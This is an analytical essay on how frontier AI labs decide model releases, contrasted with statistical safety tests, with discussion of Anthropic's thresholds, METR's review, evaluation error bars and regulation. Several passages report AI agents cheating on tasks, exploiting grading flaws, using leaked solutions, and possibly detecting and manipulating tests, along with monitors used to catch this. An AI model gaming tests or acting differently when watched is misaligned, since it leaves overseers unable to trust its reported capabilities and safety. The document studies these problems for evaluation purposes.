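| Part of a guaranteed method | Closest equivalent at the laboratories | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stated harm | A named capability, such as replacing rare weapons experts | The capability is a substitute for harm, whose frequency nobody measures |
| Limit set in advance | Published thresholds | Most are in words, and the company can revise them |
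| Untouched test data | Unpublished biology tasks | Anthropic uses the same tasks for successive models |
| Confidence bound | 95 percent intervals on some scores | The intervals do not determine the decision |
| Binding refusal | Extra safeguards, restricted access or approval by senior staff | The company can still release the model |

A Seldonian algorithm returns nothing when a candidate fails its safety test. A laboratory whose model reaches a threshold usually adds safeguards until it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Adding safeguards is a reasonable way to produce a better candidate, but a guaranteed method would then test the new candidate on fresh data. Laboratories mostly test safeguards by trying to break them. Anthropic found no critical way around Fable 5.1's filters, but such results depend on the testers' skill and provide no upper bound on how often attackers will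 succeed.

### Who has to prove what

The difference between the laboratories' rule and a safety test is clearest in the threshold for automated research, which is numerical. A model passes a safety test only if the evidence shows that it is within the limit, so weak evidence blocks its release. Anthropic's September card instead concludes that the model is below the threshold because the company does "not observe" a sustained doubling of progress caused by AI. Under that rule, a model can be released even when the evidence is weak.

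This difference mattered in November. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's private data, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If 3 is treated as an upper bound, a safety test with a limit of 2 would have failed. (METR's range is not a formal confidence interval, and the policy's definition of doubling is narrower than a general speed-up.)

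Anthropic's statements changed over eight days. On 2 November, the company warned in a stock market filing that it might soon meet the threshold and that it had in the past noticed such an acceleration only afterwards (Ghosts in the Machine, *Anthropic*, 2026). The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's overall progress.

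Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy lists work the company plans to do at that point, such as keeping central logs of all important AI development, submitting its risk reports to outside review, and having an internal team find more ways around the safeguards than participants in its public reward scheme do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company judged a version of the last goal, limited to biological and chemical weapons, complete in October.

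Outsiders can check little of the evidence that laboratories use to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

### How often evaluations state their uncertainty

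Evan Miller, of Anthropic, explained how to calculate the uncertainty of a test score in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller treated the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions that somebody could have asked. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 independent questions correctly, the 95 percent margin is about 1.9 percentage points. But tests often contain groups of related questions, such as ten about the same passage, and a model tends to get them right or wrong together. The margin then grows by a factor of

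√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the margin rises to 4.4 points. Miller found that such grouping could more than triple the standard error on popular tests.

Miller also recommended comparing models question by question. Suppose a second model scores 88 percent on the same 1,000 questions, 2 points below the first. If the questions are independent of one another but the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the difference is 1.9 points, so the difference is just statistically significant. Treating the results as separate samples would give a margin of 2.7 points, and the difference would not be significant.

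Few test developers have adopted such methods. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. Reporting is also poor. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 101,955 published results and found that the public record for the median benchmark contained 10.7 percent of the information specified in its reporting scheme. For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, leaving about 900 combinations for which results from different parties could be compared. Reporting by the developer alone was much less common for safety benchmarks than for tests of agents. *Audit Cards* (2025) attributes incomplete and inconsistent audit reports to a lack of standards. The US standards institute, NIST, has called for measures of uncertainty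 in its AI Risk Management Framework since 2023, but the framework is voluntary.

Anthropic's September card is better than this average. It gives 95 percent intervals for two of the five kinds of biology test and for an overall index of capability, on which the model scored 162, with an interval from 158 to 169. But the rules for a notable result use only the measured score, so a 0.81 on a virology task counts as above 0.80 however uncertain it is.

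Sampling error may also be a smaller problem than changes to the test software. When Anthropic updated the software that runs its virology questions, two earlier models switched rank. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant, but a confidence interval based only on the number of questions would not account for them.

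Anthropic states many of its conclusions about risk in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the claim that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" with four arguments, each of which concludes only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The strength of the combined case depends on how independent the arguments are. If each had a 20 percent chance of missing a real problem, four independent arguments would all miss it about once in 600 cases, but if they had the same flaw, the chance could remain at 20 percent.

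### What a measured rate of cheating supports

Gray Swan, a security company, sells safety tests to laboratories and advertises them as *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. In December 2026, it launched a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, agents cheated in 0.8 to 62.8 percent of runs, depending on the model. Such a large gap is good evidence that the models behave differently in these scenarios.

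The 0.8 percent average is much weaker evidence about future use. If every scenario counts equally, a model could reach that average by cheating in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating than the average. More runs of the same scenarios would make the average more precise but add no information about a new scenario.

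The sample size for a claim about new scenarios is 25, the number of scenarios tested. A model that cheated in none of them could still cheat in up to 11 percent of scenarios of the same kind, at 95 percent confidence. This limit would hold only if Gray Swan had drawn the 25 scenarios at random. Testers usually choose scenarios likely to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower.

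Test scores may also be wrong because models can cheat, and a high score obtained by cheating does not show that the model can do the task. The UK AI Security Institute uses another language model to look for cheating, and treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds because that monitor can miss cases. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI testing, searched the records of its own agent tests and found models that had obtained leaked solutions or exploited flaws in the grading.

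Language models can also undermine held-out data in a way that a spam filter cannot. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test conditions differ from normal use even when the prompts are identical, and no confidence bound corrects for that difference.

### Speed, cost and discretion

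Laboratories work under time pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report it had promised governments it would publish. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its successor on 9 November. The company has also found that a three-month testing schedule led teams to run evaluations frequently at the expense of improving them. Time pressure may help explain why laboratories reuse test tasks and rely on small panels of experts, but it cannot explain missing confidence intervals, which take seconds to calculate from existing results.

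Caution can also reduce a model's performance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, even though the two share the same weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity filters that interfered with unrelated tasks. Refusing to release a model at all would hurt the laboratory much more, because it would have nothing new to sell.

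Laboratories do sometimes withhold a model despite commercial pressure to release it. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic withheld the first Claude Mythos model from the public because it could have given attackers ways into almost all major software. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that this was the first time since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had initially kept a model from any public use. Anthropic did not need a confidence bound to recognize the danger.

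There is little evidence that laboratories lack people who know the methods. Miller's guide came from Anthropic, as did most of the team that tried to forecast rare harmful answers from small tests. No one appears to have surveyed safety staff about their statistical training, but a lack of expertise looks like a weak explanation at the largest laboratories.

The best-documented explanation is that laboratories want to keep discretion. In 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold. It explained that fixed tests may miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a fixed safety margin because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. In 2026, it revised its threshold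 for automated research in April and July, and its threshold for new weapons in May. In the July notes, Anthropic admitted that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

These are sensible reasons to change a poor test, but changing it removes the protection of fixing a limit before seeing the results. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 and thinks most such decisions are good, but calls them "a function of vibes" and asks which higher number would have changed the outcome.

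### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. This was the closest any part of these frameworks came to "no solution found". Anthropic withdrew the unconditional commitment in version 3.0 of the policy.

Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

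Withholding a model, like returning "no solution found", is harmless only if the fallback is acceptable. If Anthropic withholds a model, its customers can buy a competitor's, and the world may be no safer. This argument for release is sound in principle, but its strength depends on a prediction about competitors, and the company making that prediction would profit from releasing the model.

Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two cases. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Both commitments require strong evidence about other companies' secret work, so neither applies when the situation is uncertain. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

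In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about. The organisers cited the February decision. Their criticism is strongest on timing. Anthropic gave up the promise nine months before it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, and a promise that lapses before it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little assurance.

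Letting an outside body refuse releases would solve part of the problem, because its refusals could bind every developer. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could stop a model already in use. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an export-control directive, as Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records, and Fable 5 returned in July. The directive was binding, but it was based on export law rather than a published limit on harm.

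### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring statistical evidence in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers will have to test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The Act does not set a confidence level for these tests, and the duties do not start until December 2027. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations, including documented attempts to make the model misbehave.

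Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models agree to define in advance which risks they will accept, and to go ahead only if a model meets those criteria. Both steps are also part of a guaranteed method, but the developers choose the criteria themselves and need not prove compliance at any stated confidence level. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, also without a statistical bound. Anthropic's September card lists both the code and the California law among the rules its compliance work covers.

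A laboratory can therefore obey these rules without calculating any upper bound on harm. Legal duties do affect what companies produce. In aviation, for example, developers worked on generalisation bounds because a regulator had asked for them.

### The case for judgement

Laboratories have a good argument for relying on experts when the feared event has never happened, because there are no cases from which to draw a random sample. An expert can still judge which steps an attacker would find hardest and whether a model helps with them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how companies start with the worst possible outcomes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and study precedents such as the NotPetya attack.

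A precise bound on the wrong quantity could also create false confidence. Anthropic increasingly doubts that scores on its DNA screening test indicate whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and it plans to retire the test. Thousands of extra attempts would narrow the interval around the score without removing that doubt. In another test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran influence campaigns well enough to score in a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

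Failures can also occur outside what tests of the model cover, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even a perfect bound on how often the filters fail would not have applied to chats that bypassed them.

This defence does not cover harms that a laboratory can count, such as harmful answers to ordinary requests. Laboratories often report these harms by comparing a model with an earlier one. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer" than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. The comparison shows progress, but it does not show that either model keeps such harms within a set limit. A laboratory could instead set a limit and run a safety test with human judges, which would cost little compared with training.

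Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Without the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, the model would probably have failed a safety test that used the previous model's rate as its limit. Those instructions improved the results, so Anthropic could have submitted the model with them as a second candidate and tested it on new prompts.
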